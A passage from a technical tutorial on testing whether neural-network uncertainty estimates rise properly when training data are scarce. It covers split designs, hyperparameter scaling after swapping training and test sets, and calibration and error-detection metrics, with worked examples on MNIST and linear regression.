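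With ten folds, each row gets nine predictions from models that had no training rows in common. The variation among these predictions directly shows how much they depend on the training sample. If each model's estimated epistemic uncertainty for a row is low but the nine predictions vary widely, the models are overconfident there. Random reversed splits make this check less clean because their training sets may share rows.

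*Canonical Correlation Forests* (2015), which introduced a method based on decision trees, used this design and called it "inverted cross validation". It trained on one fold, tested on the other nine and ran 15 such tests. The methods compared much as they had in ordinary cross-validation, with changes on individual datasets. On two datasets, every method did worse than guessing the most common class, which would have been wrong 12.0% and 28.2% of the time. The experiment measured errors, not uncertainty, but it shows that a fold can be too small for a model to learn anything useful from it. Before interpreting the uncertainty, it helps to check for this and to make sure that each fold has about the same class proportions as the full table.

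Reversed cross-validation is the best choice for a small table with no official split. The number of folds sets the training size, so with 1,000 rows, ten folds give training sets of 100 rows and twenty folds give training sets of 50.

### Gap splits

A small random sample still includes examples from all regions of the data, while a gap split removes one region from the training set entirely. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* (2019) introduced gap splits to check whether a model is less certain between two regions where it has data. The procedure sorts the rows by one input, holds out the middle third for testing and trains on the two outer thirds. *Uncertainty Calibration in Bayesian Neural Networks via Distance-Aware Priors* (2022) notes that this gives one split for each input. The concrete table has eight inputs, so it yields eight splits, each with about 687 training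 rows and 343 test rows.

The training sets in a gap split are nearly seven times as large as in the reversed 90/10 split, so a gap split tests a form of distribution shift rather than scarcity. Variational inference with independent weights has particular difficulty with gaps. *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* explains that, unless the weights can vary together, any extra variation in them that would widen the predictions inside the gap also disturbs the fit outside it.

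Results on gap splits need careful interpretation because researchers usually score them by log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability density that the model gives to the true values. This score rewards accurate predictions as well as suitable uncertainty. *Depth Uncertainty in Neural Networks* (Antorán, Allingham and Hernández-Lobato, 2020) reports results for standard and gap splits of the same datasets. Variational inference ranked above only the ordinary network by log-likelihood on the standard splits, but it ranked above Monte Carlo dropout on the gap splits.

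This doesn't mean variational inference was less certain in the gaps. Thakur, Lorsung and colleagues (2020), in *Uncertainty-Aware (UNA) Bases for Deep Bayesian Regression using Multi-Headed Auxiliary Networks*, show two models with nearly the same log-likelihood, only one of which is less certain inside the gap. Directly comparing the reported uncertainty inside and outside the gap is safer than relying on log-likelihood. They also choose inputs that matter for the output, since removing the middle values of an irrelevant input takes away little that the model needs.

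Gap splits are the right choice when the training data may be missing a kind of case, as in a medical dataset with young and old patients but few in between.

### A procedure for choosing

1. If the concern is a missing region of the data, use gap splits along inputs that affect the answer. The remaining steps are for small samples.
2. For a table of up to a few thousand rows with no official split, use reversed cross-validation and choose the number of folds to match the training size of interest. Use random reversed 90/10 splits if the results have to be comparable with published ones on the usual 90/10 splits.
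3. For a larger dataset, run a subsampling series with nested subsets, down to the size expected in the application.
4. Add a swap if a fixed public split or a large number of test errors is important. Before training, find out who or what produced each part, and set aside a third set whose writers, patients or other sources appear in neither training set.
5. Train on the small part, on what remains of the large part and on a random subset of the latter that is as big as the small part. Test all three models on the third set.

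## Training on the small side

The easiest way to swap the sets is to run an existing training script on the small part of the dataset instead of the large one. However, some of the script's settings depend on the number of training examples. If nobody adjusts them, they can hide a real rise in uncertainty or produce one that has little to do with scarcity.

### The number of examples in variational inference

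Most software divides the variational objective by the number of training images $N$, so that it works with the average loss instead of the sum:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i \;+\; \frac{1}{N}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the expected loss on image $i$. The $N$ that divides the divergence from the prior may be a fixed number in the script. If it stays at 60,000 after the MNIST swap, the objective becomes

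$$\frac{1}{10{,}000}\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \ell_i + \frac{1}{60{,}000}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big) \;=\; \frac{1}{60{,}000}\Big[\,6\sum_{i=1}^{10{,}000} \ell_i + \mathrm{KL}\big(q \,\|\, p\big)\Big].$$

Each image now counts six times, which makes the weight distribution narrower without adding any information.

For example, suppose a model has one unknown, an average, and estimates it from measurements with a standard deviation of 1, starting from a very broad prior.

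| Measurements | $N$ in the objective | Reported standard deviation | Actual standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 60,000 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| 10,000 | 60,000 | 0.004 | 0.010 |

With the wrong $N$, the model's uncertainty is the same as before the swap, although its error is typically 2.4 times as large. Its 95% intervals contain the true value only 58% of the time. A neural network won't match these numbers exactly, but the coding error would make the method look overconfident. In a subsampling series, the effect of this mistake grows at each smaller size. With 100 images and $N$ still at 60,000, every image counts 600 times.

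The batch size can cause a similar mistake. If the program averages the loss over each batch, the divergence needs a factor of $1/N$ whatever the batch size. Posch and colleagues sum the loss over each batch, so their formula multiplies the divergence by the batch size divided by $N$. With their batches of 64, this factor is 64/60,000 on the usual split and should be 64/10,000 after the swap. Both conventions are correct, but mixing them makes the divergence term 64 times too large or too small.

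Scaling mistakes get into published work. *How Good is the Bayes Posterior in Deep Neural Networks Really?* (Wenzel, Roth and colleagues, 2020) lists four papers whose sampling methods made the posterior narrower than Bayes' rule implies. One did so because of an implementation mistake, and the original code for another did so inadvertently. The implementation mistake in effect counted every example $\sqrt{n}$ times, which would be 245 times for 60,000 images and 100 times for 10,000. In the model with one unknown, uncertainty would rise by a factor of 3.8 after a swap instead of 2.4, so a scaling error can also exaggerate how much uncertainty rises when data is scarce.

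Such an error may not show up in the recorded training loss. Posch and colleagues' program applies the divergence's effect directly to the weight updates without computing the divergence, so its loss curve measures only how well the network fits the images. To check for the error, one can train on the small part twice, with $N$ set to 10,000 and then to 60,000. The first run should produce wider weight distributions. If it doesn't, the program may not be using $N$, or training may have been too short for the widths to change.

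### Deliberate changes to the weight of the prior

Many researchers deliberately reduce the influence of the prior by multiplying the divergence by a factor $\lambda$ below 1. Wenzel and colleagues found values from 1/2 down to 0.00001 in published variational methods. *A statistical theory of cold posteriors in deep neural networks* (2020) calls this tempering and distinguishes it from a cold posterior, which sharpens the prior as well as the influence of the data. Leaving $N$ at 60,000 is the same as tempering with $\lambda = 1/6$, but only in the swapped run.

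A deliberately chosen $\lambda$ does less harm to the comparison if it is the same on both splits. In the model with one unknown, the factor of 1/100 from the published swap makes both distributions ten times too narrow but leaves their ratio at 2.4. Tuning $\lambda$ separately for each split would change the ratio, so the difference in reported uncertainty would partly reflect the tuning. Separate tuning is tempting because a narrower posterior often scores better. Wenzel and colleagues trained a mid-sized image network on CIFAR-10 and found that counting the data more than ten times over clearly improved both its accuracy and its loss on test images.

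Even with the right $N$ and no tempering, variational inference can get the uncertainty wrong. Its usual form, which treats the weights as independent, has a reputation for underestimating uncertainty, but it can also overestimate it. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) prove in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance* that, in linear regression with a standard prior, its average predictive variance is at least as large as that of the exact posterior when test inputs resemble the training inputs. For example, suppose two inputs always have the same value. The training data then constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. Independent bell curves can't be narrow for the sum and wide for the difference, so they end up too wide for the sum, and predictions on such inputs depend only on the sum. The reported variance can be almost twice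 the exact one.

A somewhat narrower posterior can therefore give better predictions in this setting. That could justify using the same $\lambda$ on both splits, but it wouldn't justify using a wrong $N$, because that narrows the posterior only after the swap.

### Weight decay in Monte Carlo dropout

Monte Carlo dropout has no explicit divergence term, but its weight decay, the penalty on large weights, plays the same role. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, derive the method as a form of variational inference and obtain the weight decay

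$$d = \frac{p\,l^2}{2N\kappa}.$$

Here $p$ is the probability of keeping a unit, $l$ is larger when the prior favours smaller weights, and $\kappa$ is the precision of the data (one divided by the noise variance), which is 1 for classification. With the same prior and dropout rate, the weight decay $d$ is proportional to $1/N$, so training on a sixth of the images requires six times the weight decay. The 0.0005 used in the published swap would become 0.003. Keeping it at 0.0005 is equivalent to using a prior 2.4 times as wide for the swapped run.

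The effect on uncertainty is less predictable than in variational inference with learned widths. The dropout rate is fixed, so the spread of each weight depends only on that rate and on the weight's size. Weaker decay allows larger weights, which tend to push the probabilities towards 0 and 1. But larger weights also change more when dropout removes a unit, so the passes may disagree more. Confidence and mutual information could therefore both rise.

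For regression there is another trap. Gal and Ghahramani suggest working out $\kappa$ from the weight decay by rearranging the formula, which makes the noise variance

$$\frac{1}{\kappa} = \frac{2Nd}{p\,l^2}.$$

Adding this noise variance to the variance between passes gives the total predictive variance. If someone updates $N$ after a six-to-one swap but leaves $d$ unchanged, the reported noise variance falls to a sixth of its previous value, and the model seems more certain because it had less data. Scaling $d$ to compensate keeps the noise variance the same.

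The same rule applies to ordinary networks, including the members of a deep ensemble, if one treats weight decay as a prior. Wenzel and colleagues show that the penalty per example is then the negative log prior divided by the number of examples. One can instead tune the decay for each training size, but then the prior changes along with the amount of data.

### Epochs and updates

Most scripts set the length of training in epochs, or passes through the training set. With a batch size of 100, one epoch is 600 weight updates on the large part of MNIST but 100 on the small part. The table compares two rules for a script that trains for 100 epochs on the large part.

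| Rule | Large part | Small part | Main risk on the small part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same number of epochs | 100 epochs, 60,000 updates | 100 epochs, 10,000 updates | Underfitting |
| Same number of updates | 100 epochs, 60,000 updates | 600 epochs, 60,000 updates | Overfitting |

Under the first rule, the network makes only a sixth as many updates to its random starting weights. If it hasn't finished learning, its predictions will be less confident. Training longer on the same images could remove this drop in confidence, which could be mistaken for a proper response to scarce data.

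The learning rate can add to the difference. In the published swap, it falls from 0.01 to about 0.006 after 10,000 updates and 0.002 after 60,000. A shorter run therefore ends with larger steps and may leave the weights less settled. Posch and colleagues write that their three conventional networks converged in much the same way, but they don't give the number of updates in the swapped run.

de Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, looked at the effect of training length on Two Moons, an artificial dataset with two interlocking crescents of points, one for each class. They ran a subsampling series with Monte Carlo dropout and trained for 100 epochs at every size. With few points, the network drew a much simpler boundary between the crescents and reported more aleatoric uncertainty. The crescents had not become any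 noisier, and the network was underfitting. De Jong and colleagues conclude that underfitting can make epistemic uncertainty look aleatoric, whatever formula separates the two.

The check is only a visual comparison on a toy problem, but it shows why total uncertainty alone can mislead. A rise in total uncertainty would look like success even if the network just needed more updates. If most of the rise is aleatoric, one possible cause is too few updates.

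De Jong and colleagues therefore made the number of epochs inversely proportional to the size of the training set in their main experiments, which keeps the number of updates roughly constant. Their training subsets ranged from 1% to 100% of each dataset, so the smallest needed 100 times as many epochs as the full set. The aleatoric estimate still usually changed with the size of the training set, so underfitting was not the only problem.

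Keeping the number of updates constant is also risky, because after 600 passes a network may have memorised its 10,000 images and become overconfident as a result. Someone with only 10,000 images might well have stopped training sooner, so it would be unfair to blame the uncertainty method alone for the overconfidence.

Another run on the large part, for only 10,000 updates (about 17 epochs), helps separate the effect of scarce data from that of training length. If this network is about as uncertain as one trained on the small part for 10,000 updates, scarcity has added little. It also helps to save the small-part network at several points, such as 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 updates, and report its uncertainty at each. If its uncertainty is higher at every point than that of the network trained on the large part, training length probably isn't the explanation.

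Each method needs enough updates on both splits, but the number can differ between methods. De Jong and colleagues trained Flipout, a form of variational inference, for 500 epochs and their other methods for 100.

### Paying for validation data

Researchers often hold back some labelled examples as validation data, which they use to choose settings. Early stopping ends training when the loss on these examples stops improving. Temperature scaling uses them to correct the network's confidence after training. It divides the network's raw outputs by a single number before turning them into probabilities, and a number above 1 makes the probabilities less extreme.

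After a swap, the test set has 60,000 labelled images, and using a few thousand of them for validation removes some of the scarcity that the experiment is meant to test. With 5,000 validation images taken from the test set, the procedure uses 15,000 labels instead of 10,000. Temperature scaling is the worst case because it directly corrects overconfidence. It could make a network that was badly overconfident after training on the small part look well calibrated, but someone who had only 10,000 images could not have made that correction.

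The validation data should therefore come from the small part. Holding out 1,000 images, for example, leaves 9,000 for training, so $N$ is also 9,000. For MNIST, holding out whole writers is better, as for the third set.

Small validation sets give noisy error estimates. At a 2% error rate, a model misclassifies about 20 of 1,000 images, and the standard error is 0.44 percentage points, which is too large to choose between settings that differ by a few tenths of a point. This noise is one effect of scarce data, and a user with a small dataset would face it too.

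De Jong and colleagues give the opposite advice on early stopping. They say that the validation data must not come from the training subset, because a smaller validation set adds noise and can end training too soon. That makes sense for their purpose, which is to isolate how the number of training examples affects the uncertainty estimates. But a swap meant to show what happens to someone with little data should take the validation data from the small training set. Fixing the number of updates in advance, instead of using early stopping, avoids the conflict. De Jong and colleagues did this in their largest experiment, on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, because early stopping had caused underfitting there.

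Cross-validation within the small part makes better use of the labels. With five folds, each network trains on 8,000 images and makes predictions for the other 2,000, so all 10,000 images get validation predictions. One can use these predictions to choose the settings and the temperature, then train a final network on the whole small part. This takes about five times as much computing for each setting, and the temperature may not be exactly right for the final network, which trains on more data.

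Settings from earlier work can also contain information from the large part. If someone chose a dropout rate because it worked well with 60,000 images, the swapped run benefits from those images too. De Jong and colleagues tried nine rates on CIFAR-10 and found that the choice of dropout rate substantially changed how well the epistemic estimate followed the size of the training set. Removing all such information is usually impossible, but using the same rate on both splits at least avoids adding another difference.

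### Augmentation and pretrained weights

Data augmentation creates altered copies of the training images, for example by shifting or rotating a digit slightly. The copies add the information that these changes don't affect the label. Augmentation usually helps more when data are scarce, since 60,000 images already contain many slightly shifted and rotated digits. It can therefore reduce the real difference in epistemic uncertainty between the two splits.

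Augmentation also makes $N$ ambiguous. *Towards Improved Variational Inference for Deep Bayesian Models* (2024) reports the argument that augmentation supplies more data than a simple use of Bayes' rule accounts for. Wenzel and colleagues mention two papers that count the data 5 or 10 times to adjust for this. But five rotated copies of one digit provide less information than five digits from different people, and nobody knows the right factor in general.

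A swap is easiest to interpret without data augmentation. Wenzel and colleagues' networks predicted better with an artificially narrow posterior, and *Disentangling the Roles of Curation, Data-Augmentation and the Prior* (2021) confirms that this advantage disappears when augmentation is switched off. If the application needs augmentation, $N$ should remain the number of original images on both splits. If the program saves the augmented copies as files, counting files would give the wrong $N$, because six versions of each of 10,000 digits would bring the count back to 60,000.

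Pretrained weights bring in far more outside data. De Jong and colleagues took a network already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned three copies of it on CIFAR-10, using training subsets of different sizes. The ensemble's estimated epistemic uncertainty was very low, much lower than that of their ensemble trained from scratch. It also correlated less strongly with the loss of accuracy on smaller subsets (0.73 instead of 0.96).

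Part of this may be correct, since a network that has already learned from a million photographs has less left to learn about cats and trucks. But all three copies started from the same weights, so they were less likely to disagree than networks with different random starts. The two ensembles also differed in network design and number of members (three and ten), so the comparison doesn't show how much of the difference comes from pretraining.

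The networks should start from random weights if the swap is meant to test how a method responds to having only 10,000 images. Anyone who plans to use pretrained weights in practice should run the swap with them, but the result then applies to fine-tuning.

### A checklist for the swapped run

| Setting | What to do on the small part | MNIST example |
|---|---|---|
| Network, dropout rate, batch size and prior | Hold fixed | Batch size 100 |
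| Number of ensemble members or passes | Hold fixed | 100 passes |
| Deliberate factor $\lambda$ on the divergence | Hold fixed | 1/100 |
| Augmentation and type of starting weights | Hold fixed | No augmentation, random start |
| Number of updates and learning-rate schedule | Hold fixed, then check shorter runs | 60,000 updates |
| $N$ in the variational objective | Set to the number of original images used for training | 60,000 becomes 10,000 |
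| Weight decay treated as a prior | Multiply by old $N$ / new $N$ | 0.0005 becomes 0.003 |
| Number of epochs | Multiply by old $N$ / new $N$ | 100 becomes 600 |
| Validation data | Take from the small part and reduce $N$ to match | 1,000 for validation, 9,000 for training |

The write-up should give the following for both splits:

- the value of $N$ that the program used, any factor $\lambda$ and the weight decay
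- the number of epochs and updates, and the learning rate at the end
- the final training loss, with the divergence listed separately
- the source and size of the validation set, and every setting chosen with it
- the uncertainty before and after temperature scaling
- any augmentation, pretrained weights or settings taken from work on the full dataset

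## Measuring whether uncertainty rose enough

"High uncertainty" after a swap can mean three things, each of which needs its own measure: the model's uncertainty is higher than before the swap, it matches the model's error rate, or it is higher for the images the model gets wrong than for the others.

| Question | Measure |
|---|---|
| Did uncertainty rise when the training set shrank? | Change in mean mutual information |
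| Does uncertainty match the error rate? | Calibration gap, expected calibration error, negative log-likelihood; interval coverage for regression |
| Is uncertainty higher on the inputs the model gets wrong? | Area under the curve for separating errors from correct answers |

In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested calibration separately from how uncertainty changes with more data. They trained six methods on subsamples of 250 to 10,000 examples from an artificial two-class dataset. The average uncertainty of evidential deep learning rose as the training set grew, which a calibration check alone would not have shown, because all six methods were reasonably well calibrated on the test set.

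The measures below compare a model trained on the small part of a dataset with one trained on the large part, both tested on the same third set.

### Change in mutual information

For $n$ test images, the change in mean mutual information is

$$\Delta I = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[I_{\text{small}}(x_i) - I_{\text{large}}(x_i)\big],$$

where $I_{\text{small}}$ and $I_{\text{large}}$ come from the models trained on the small and large parts. A positive value means that epistemic uncertainty rose. The two means are worth reporting as well, because a rise of 0.003 bits is large if the starting value was 0.0006 and negligible if it was 0.5.

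The same saved predictions also show how much the estimated aleatoric uncertainty changed, which it may do even though the true value stays the same. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on calibrating both kinds of uncertainty together, found that the aleatoric estimate increased on average when the training set grew. A swap shrinks the training set, so the same tendency would lower the aleatoric estimate and could cancel out a rise in mutual information. Total uncertainty would then stay flat even though the epistemic part had risen.

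A positive $\Delta I$ doesn't show that the rise was the right size. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024) points out that mutual information only estimates how much a model's predictive entropy would fall with unlimited further data, and that the estimate can be far off.

### Why mutual information should rise

For an exact Bayesian model, more data cannot increase mutual information on average. Fellaji, Pennerath and colleagues (2024), in *On the Calibration of Epistemic Uncertainty*, give a short proof. Let $Y$ be the label of a test image, $W$ the weights, $D$ the training data so far and $Y'$ the label of one more training image. The weights and the new label together carry some information about $Y$, and one can add it up in either order:

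$$I(Y;W \mid D) + I(Y;Y' \mid W,D) \;=\; I(Y;Y' \mid D) + I(Y;W \mid Y',D).$$

If the labels are independent once the weights are known, the new label adds nothing to the weights, so the second term on the left is zero. Rearranging gives

$$I(Y;W \mid D) - I(Y;W \mid Y',D) \;=\; I(Y;Y' \mid D) \;\ge\; 0.$$

The left-hand side is how much the mutual information falls, on average, when one example is added. It equals the information the new label gives about the test label. So adding another crossed seven to the training set should reduce the uncertainty about a crossed seven in the test set more than adding another zero would.

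A swap replaces one training set with another instead of adding to it. The result still applies if both sets are random samples from the same source, because the average then depends only on the number of examples.

For a particular dataset, mutual information can rise with more data. Suppose a coin has two heads with probability 0.9 and two tails with probability 0.1. The mutual information between the next toss and the type of coin is 0.47 bits. A friend who is right nine times out of ten then reports what is on the coin. If the report is "tails", the two types become equally likely and mutual information rises to 1 bit. If it is "heads", mutual information falls to about 0.1 bits. The probability of a "heads" report is 0.82, so the average mutual information after the report is 0.26 bits, lower than before.

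*Minimum Excess Risk in Bayesian Learning* (Xu and Raginsky, 2020) defines epistemic uncertainty as the extra loss from not knowing the true weights, and proves that it cannot increase on average with more data, for any loss function. The result for mutual information is the special case of logarithmic loss. The proof assumes that the true weights come from the prior, so the result is not guaranteed for a model whose prior or structure is wrong.

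*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) describes a case where adding more of the same training data never reduces mutual information. There are two possible inputs, and all training examples have the first one, with labels that are fair coin flips. The label of the second input depends on a hidden bit that has no effect on the first. Mutual information for the second input stays at 1 bit however many training examples there are, but a single example of that input would reduce it to zero. In a swap, mutual information could likewise stay flat for a kind of test image that is missing from both training sets, and this would not be a fault in the method.

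Young also shows that mutual information can rise on average when the labels are not independent given the unknown quantity. In his example, the unknown quantity is which of two families of functions is right, and the function itself is also unknown.

Deep ensembles, Monte Carlo dropout and variational inference only approximate the posterior, so their mutual information may move in the wrong direction. Fellaji and colleagues blame the approximation when this happens, rather than mutual information itself. Grefsrud and colleagues would also suspect a badly specified model or a bug in the code.

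### How large a rise to expect

Linear regression is simple enough to calculate the expected rise. Suppose the output is a weighted sum of $d$ inputs plus noise with variance 1, and the inputs are uncorrelated with mean 0 and variance 1. With a very broad prior, the posterior covariance of the weights is $(X^\top X)^{-1}$, where $X$ is the table of $N$ training inputs. For large $N$, $X^\top X$ is close to $N$ times the identity matrix, so each weight has a variance of about $1/N$. The epistemic variance of a prediction at input $x$ is then

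$$x^\top (X^\top X)^{-1} x \;\approx\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{d} x_j^2,$$

which averages $d/N$ over test inputs.

The approximation is poor when $N$ is not much larger than $d$. For normally distributed inputs, a result in *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) gives the exact average, $d/(N-d-1)$. The table uses $d = 50$, and its last column uses Xu and Raginsky's formula for mutual information in this model, the average of $\tfrac12\log_2(1 + v)$, where $v$ is the epistemic variance.

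| $N$ | $d/N$ | Exact epistemic variance | Total variance | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60,000 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 1.0008 | 0.0006 |
| 10,000 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 1.005 | 0.0036 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 1.02 | 2.02 | 0.5 |

Cutting the training set from 60,000 to 10,000 examples multiplies the epistemic variance by six and the epistemic standard deviation by about 2.4. Mutual information also rises about sixfold, because it is nearly proportional to the variance when the variance is small. But total variance rises by only 0.4%, and a 95% prediction interval widens from ±1.961 to ±1.965, so a correct method would give a flat total here. With 100 examples, the total variance should be about twice as large, and a flat total would be a clear failure.

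Less noisy data would not make the rise in total uncertainty easier to see. With noise variance $\sigma^2$, the epistemic variance is about $\sigma^2 d/N$, so its ratio to the noise variance is about $d/N$ at any noise level.

These reference numbers for linear regression are not targets for neural networks. Xu and Raginsky show that in smooth models with $d$ parameters, mutual information is at most about $d/(2N)$ for large $N$, measured with natural logarithms. For LeNet, with 430,000 weights and 10,000 images, this bound is 31 bits. Mutual information can't exceed 3.32 bits when there are only ten possible digits, so the formula isn't useful for a network with this many weights.

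### Calibration gap

For a classifier, the drop in accuracy is a better guide to how much confidence should fall. On average, an exact Bayesian model with the right prior is correct as often as its confidence indicates, whatever the size of the training set. If its accuracy falls by two percentage points after a swap, its mean confidence should also fall by two points.

The calibration gap measures how far a model is from this. With $c_i$ for the confidence on image $i$, and $a_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise, it is

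$$\text{gap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i).$$

The following case is hypothetical.

| Training set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Calibration gap | Errors per 10,000 images | Errors implied by confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large part | 99% | 99.2% | 0.2 points | 100 | 80 |
| Small part | 97% | 99.0% | 2.0 points | 300 | 100 |

The model became less certain, but the fall in its mean confidence accounts for only 20 of the 200 additional errors it makes per 10,000 images. The calibration gap is ten times as large as before. Looking only at whether confidence fell would not reveal that the model is now clearly overconfident.

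### Expected calibration error

The calibration gap can be zero because overconfidence on some images cancels underconfidence on others. Suppose a model is 99% confident on half of the images and 91% confident on the rest, and its accuracy is 95% on both halves. Its mean confidence is also 95%, so the gap is zero even though each confidence level is off by four percentage points.

Expected calibration error avoids this by sorting the images into $K$ bins by confidence and comparing confidence with accuracy in each bin:

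$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{n_k}{n}\,\big|\text{conf}_k - \text{acc}_k\big|.$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of images in bin $k$, and $\text{conf}_k$ and $\text{acc}_k$ are their mean confidence and accuracy. In the example, the error is 4 percentage points. The error uses absolute values, so the calibration gap is still needed to tell overconfidence from underconfidence.

The expected calibration error depends on how the confidences are binned. On MNIST, most confidences are close to 1, so ten bins of equal width would put nearly all images into the last one. Bins with equal numbers of images are more informative. *On the Usefulness of the Fit-on-Test View on Evaluating Calibration of Classifiers* (Kängsepp, Valk and Kull, 2025) proves that computing the expected calibration error amounts to fitting a calibration curve to the test data. Using too many bins can therefore overfit the test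 set, and the paper proposes choosing the number by cross-validation.

Chance differences between confidence and accuracy also tend to increase the calibration error, especially when bins contain few images. A model tested on 10,000 images can therefore look worse calibrated than one tested on 60,000, even if both are equally well calibrated. Using the same test images and the same number of bins for both models avoids this.

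### Negative log-likelihood

Negative log-likelihood needs no bins. It is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct class:

$$\text{NLL} = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(y_i \mid x_i).$$

Confident errors add a lot to the sum. An image adds 1.2 if the model gave the correct digit a probability of 0.3, but 6.9 if the probability was 0.001.

The score also rewards accuracy, so it will usually get worse after a swap even if the model's uncertainty is exactly right. Subtracting the mean entropy of the predictions, also computed with natural logarithms, from the score separates the two effects. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* explains that entropy is the expected logarithmic loss if the model's probabilities are right. If the actual loss is higher than the mean entropy, the model is overconfident by this measure. If the difference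 grows after the swap, uncertainty rose too little.

### Interval coverage for regression

A regression model predicts a number, so there is no accuracy to compare with its confidence. Instead, one can check how often its prediction intervals contain the observed value. If the interval for test input $x_i$ runs from $L_i$ to $U_i$, the coverage is

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\{L_i \le y_i \le U_i\},$$

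where $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. For 95% intervals, it should be about 0.95. Very wide intervals achieve high coverage trivially, so the average width should be reported too.

Coverage is not sensitive to epistemic uncertainty when the noise is much larger. In the linear regression above, a method that ignores epistemic uncertainty would use intervals of ±1.96 at every training size. Their coverage would still be 94.9% with 10,000 training examples, but would drop to about 83% with 100. Coverage after a swap of MNIST's size could therefore look perfect even if the method reports no epistemic uncertainty.

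Coverage can also be right on average but wrong for individual inputs. Sluijterman and colleagues simulated data with few training examples in the middle of the input range. They compared Monte Carlo dropout with a bootstrap, which trains many networks on random resamples of the data. Dropout's 80% prediction intervals covered 83.1% of the test points, closer to the target than the bootstrap's 86.8%. But dropout's confidence intervals for the underlying function narrowed where data were scarce, while the bootstrap's widened, as they should.

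In simulated data, one can find such problems by generating many training sets and computing coverage separately for each input. With real data, a partial substitute is to compare interval coverage and width between sparse and dense regions.

### Separating errors from correct answers

A user who wants to check doubtful answers by hand needs the errors to have higher uncertainty than the correct answers. The usual measure of this is the area under the ROC curve, or AUROC. The curve plots the share of errors above each uncertainty threshold against the share of correct answers above it. The overlap rule in the published MNIST experiment gives only one point on this curve.

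The area equals the probability that a randomly chosen error has higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct answer, with ties counting as half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_e n_c}\sum_{i \in \text{errors}}\;\sum_{j \in \text{correct}}\Big[\mathbf{1}\{u_i > u_j\} + \tfrac12\,\mathbf{1}\{u_i = u_j\}\Big].$$

Here $n_e$ and $n_c$ are the numbers of errors and correct answers, and $u$ is the uncertainty. For example, suppose two errors have uncertainties of 0.9 and 0.3, and three correct answers have 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5. The error has the higher uncertainty in five of the six pairs, so the area is 0.83. An area of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

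Mutual information is not always the best choice for $u$, because it can be zero for an ambiguous digit that the model often misclassifies. The area is also worth computing for total entropy and for one minus the confidence.

A model's level of uncertainty is a poor guide to how well that uncertainty separates errors from correct predictions. Fellaji and colleagues trained small networks on nested subsets of MNIST, from 0.5% to 100% of the training data, and tested them all on the same test set. The table shows their results averaged over all training-set and network sizes. Static calibration error is similar to expected calibration error but measures each class separately.

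| Method | Mean mutual information | Static calibration error | AUROC for errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deep ensemble | 0.014 | 0.008 | 0.934 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.067 | 0.006 | 0.925 |
| Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing | 0.040 | 0.066 | 0.738 |
| Evidential deep learning | 0.087 | 0.034 | 0.878 |
| Conflictual deep ensemble | 0.245 | 0.012 | 0.932 |

In a conflictual deep ensemble, each network slightly favours a different class, which makes the networks disagree when data are scarce. This ensemble had more than 17 times as much mutual information as the ordinary one, but separated errors from correct answers about equally well. Monte Carlo dropout with label smoothing, which trains a network towards less extreme probabilities, had more mutual information than the ordinary ensemble but was much worse at both calibration and separating errors from correct answers.

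### When uncertainty is high everywhere

A method can pass the test of rising uncertainty by reporting high uncertainty for every input. The table shows four hypothetical models after a swap. All are 97% accurate, and before the swap all had a mean confidence of 99.2%. 90% of the test images are easy, with 99.5% accuracy, and the rest are hard, with 74.5% accuracy. The negative log-likelihood is calculated as if each model spreads the remaining probability evenly over the other nine digits, and the AUROC uses one minus the confidence as the uncertainty.

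| Confidence on easy images | Confidence on hard images | Calibration gap (points) | Expected calibration error (points) | Negative log-likelihood | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | −47 | 47 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 97% | 97% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 99.9% | 90.9% | 2 | 2 | 0.17 | 0.89 |
| 99.5% | 74.5% | 0 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.89 |

Mean confidence fell in all four models after the swap. The model with 50% confidence on every image is badly underconfident. Raising its confidence to 97% on every image would fix the calibration, but a user still couldn't tell which answers to check.

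The model with 99.9% and 90.9% confidence separates errors from correct answers as well as the model in the last row does, but it is overconfident, especially on the hard images. Its negative log-likelihood is still better than that of the model with 97% confidence everywhere, because the score depends both on calibration and on telling easy images from hard ones. Ranking the models by negative log-likelihood alone would therefore hide the overconfidence. Subtracting the mean entropy from the negative log-likelihood reveals it, since the difference is about 0.11 for the overconfident model and zero for the two calibrated ones.

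## What overconfidence looks like with little data, and why it arises

A large network usually learns to classify a small training set perfectly. Its accuracy on new images falls as the training set shrinks, but its confidence falls much less, so the calibration gap widens.

Zhao, Chen and Oymak (2020), in *On the Role of Dataset Quality and Heterogeneity in Model Confidence*, trained the same network on 5%, 10%, 60% and 100% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-100, a set of small colour photographs in 100 classes. Overconfidence increased as the share of images fell. In another experiment, they trained a single network on a tenth of the training images for half of the classes and all of them for the rest. The table shows its results on test images from each half of the classes.

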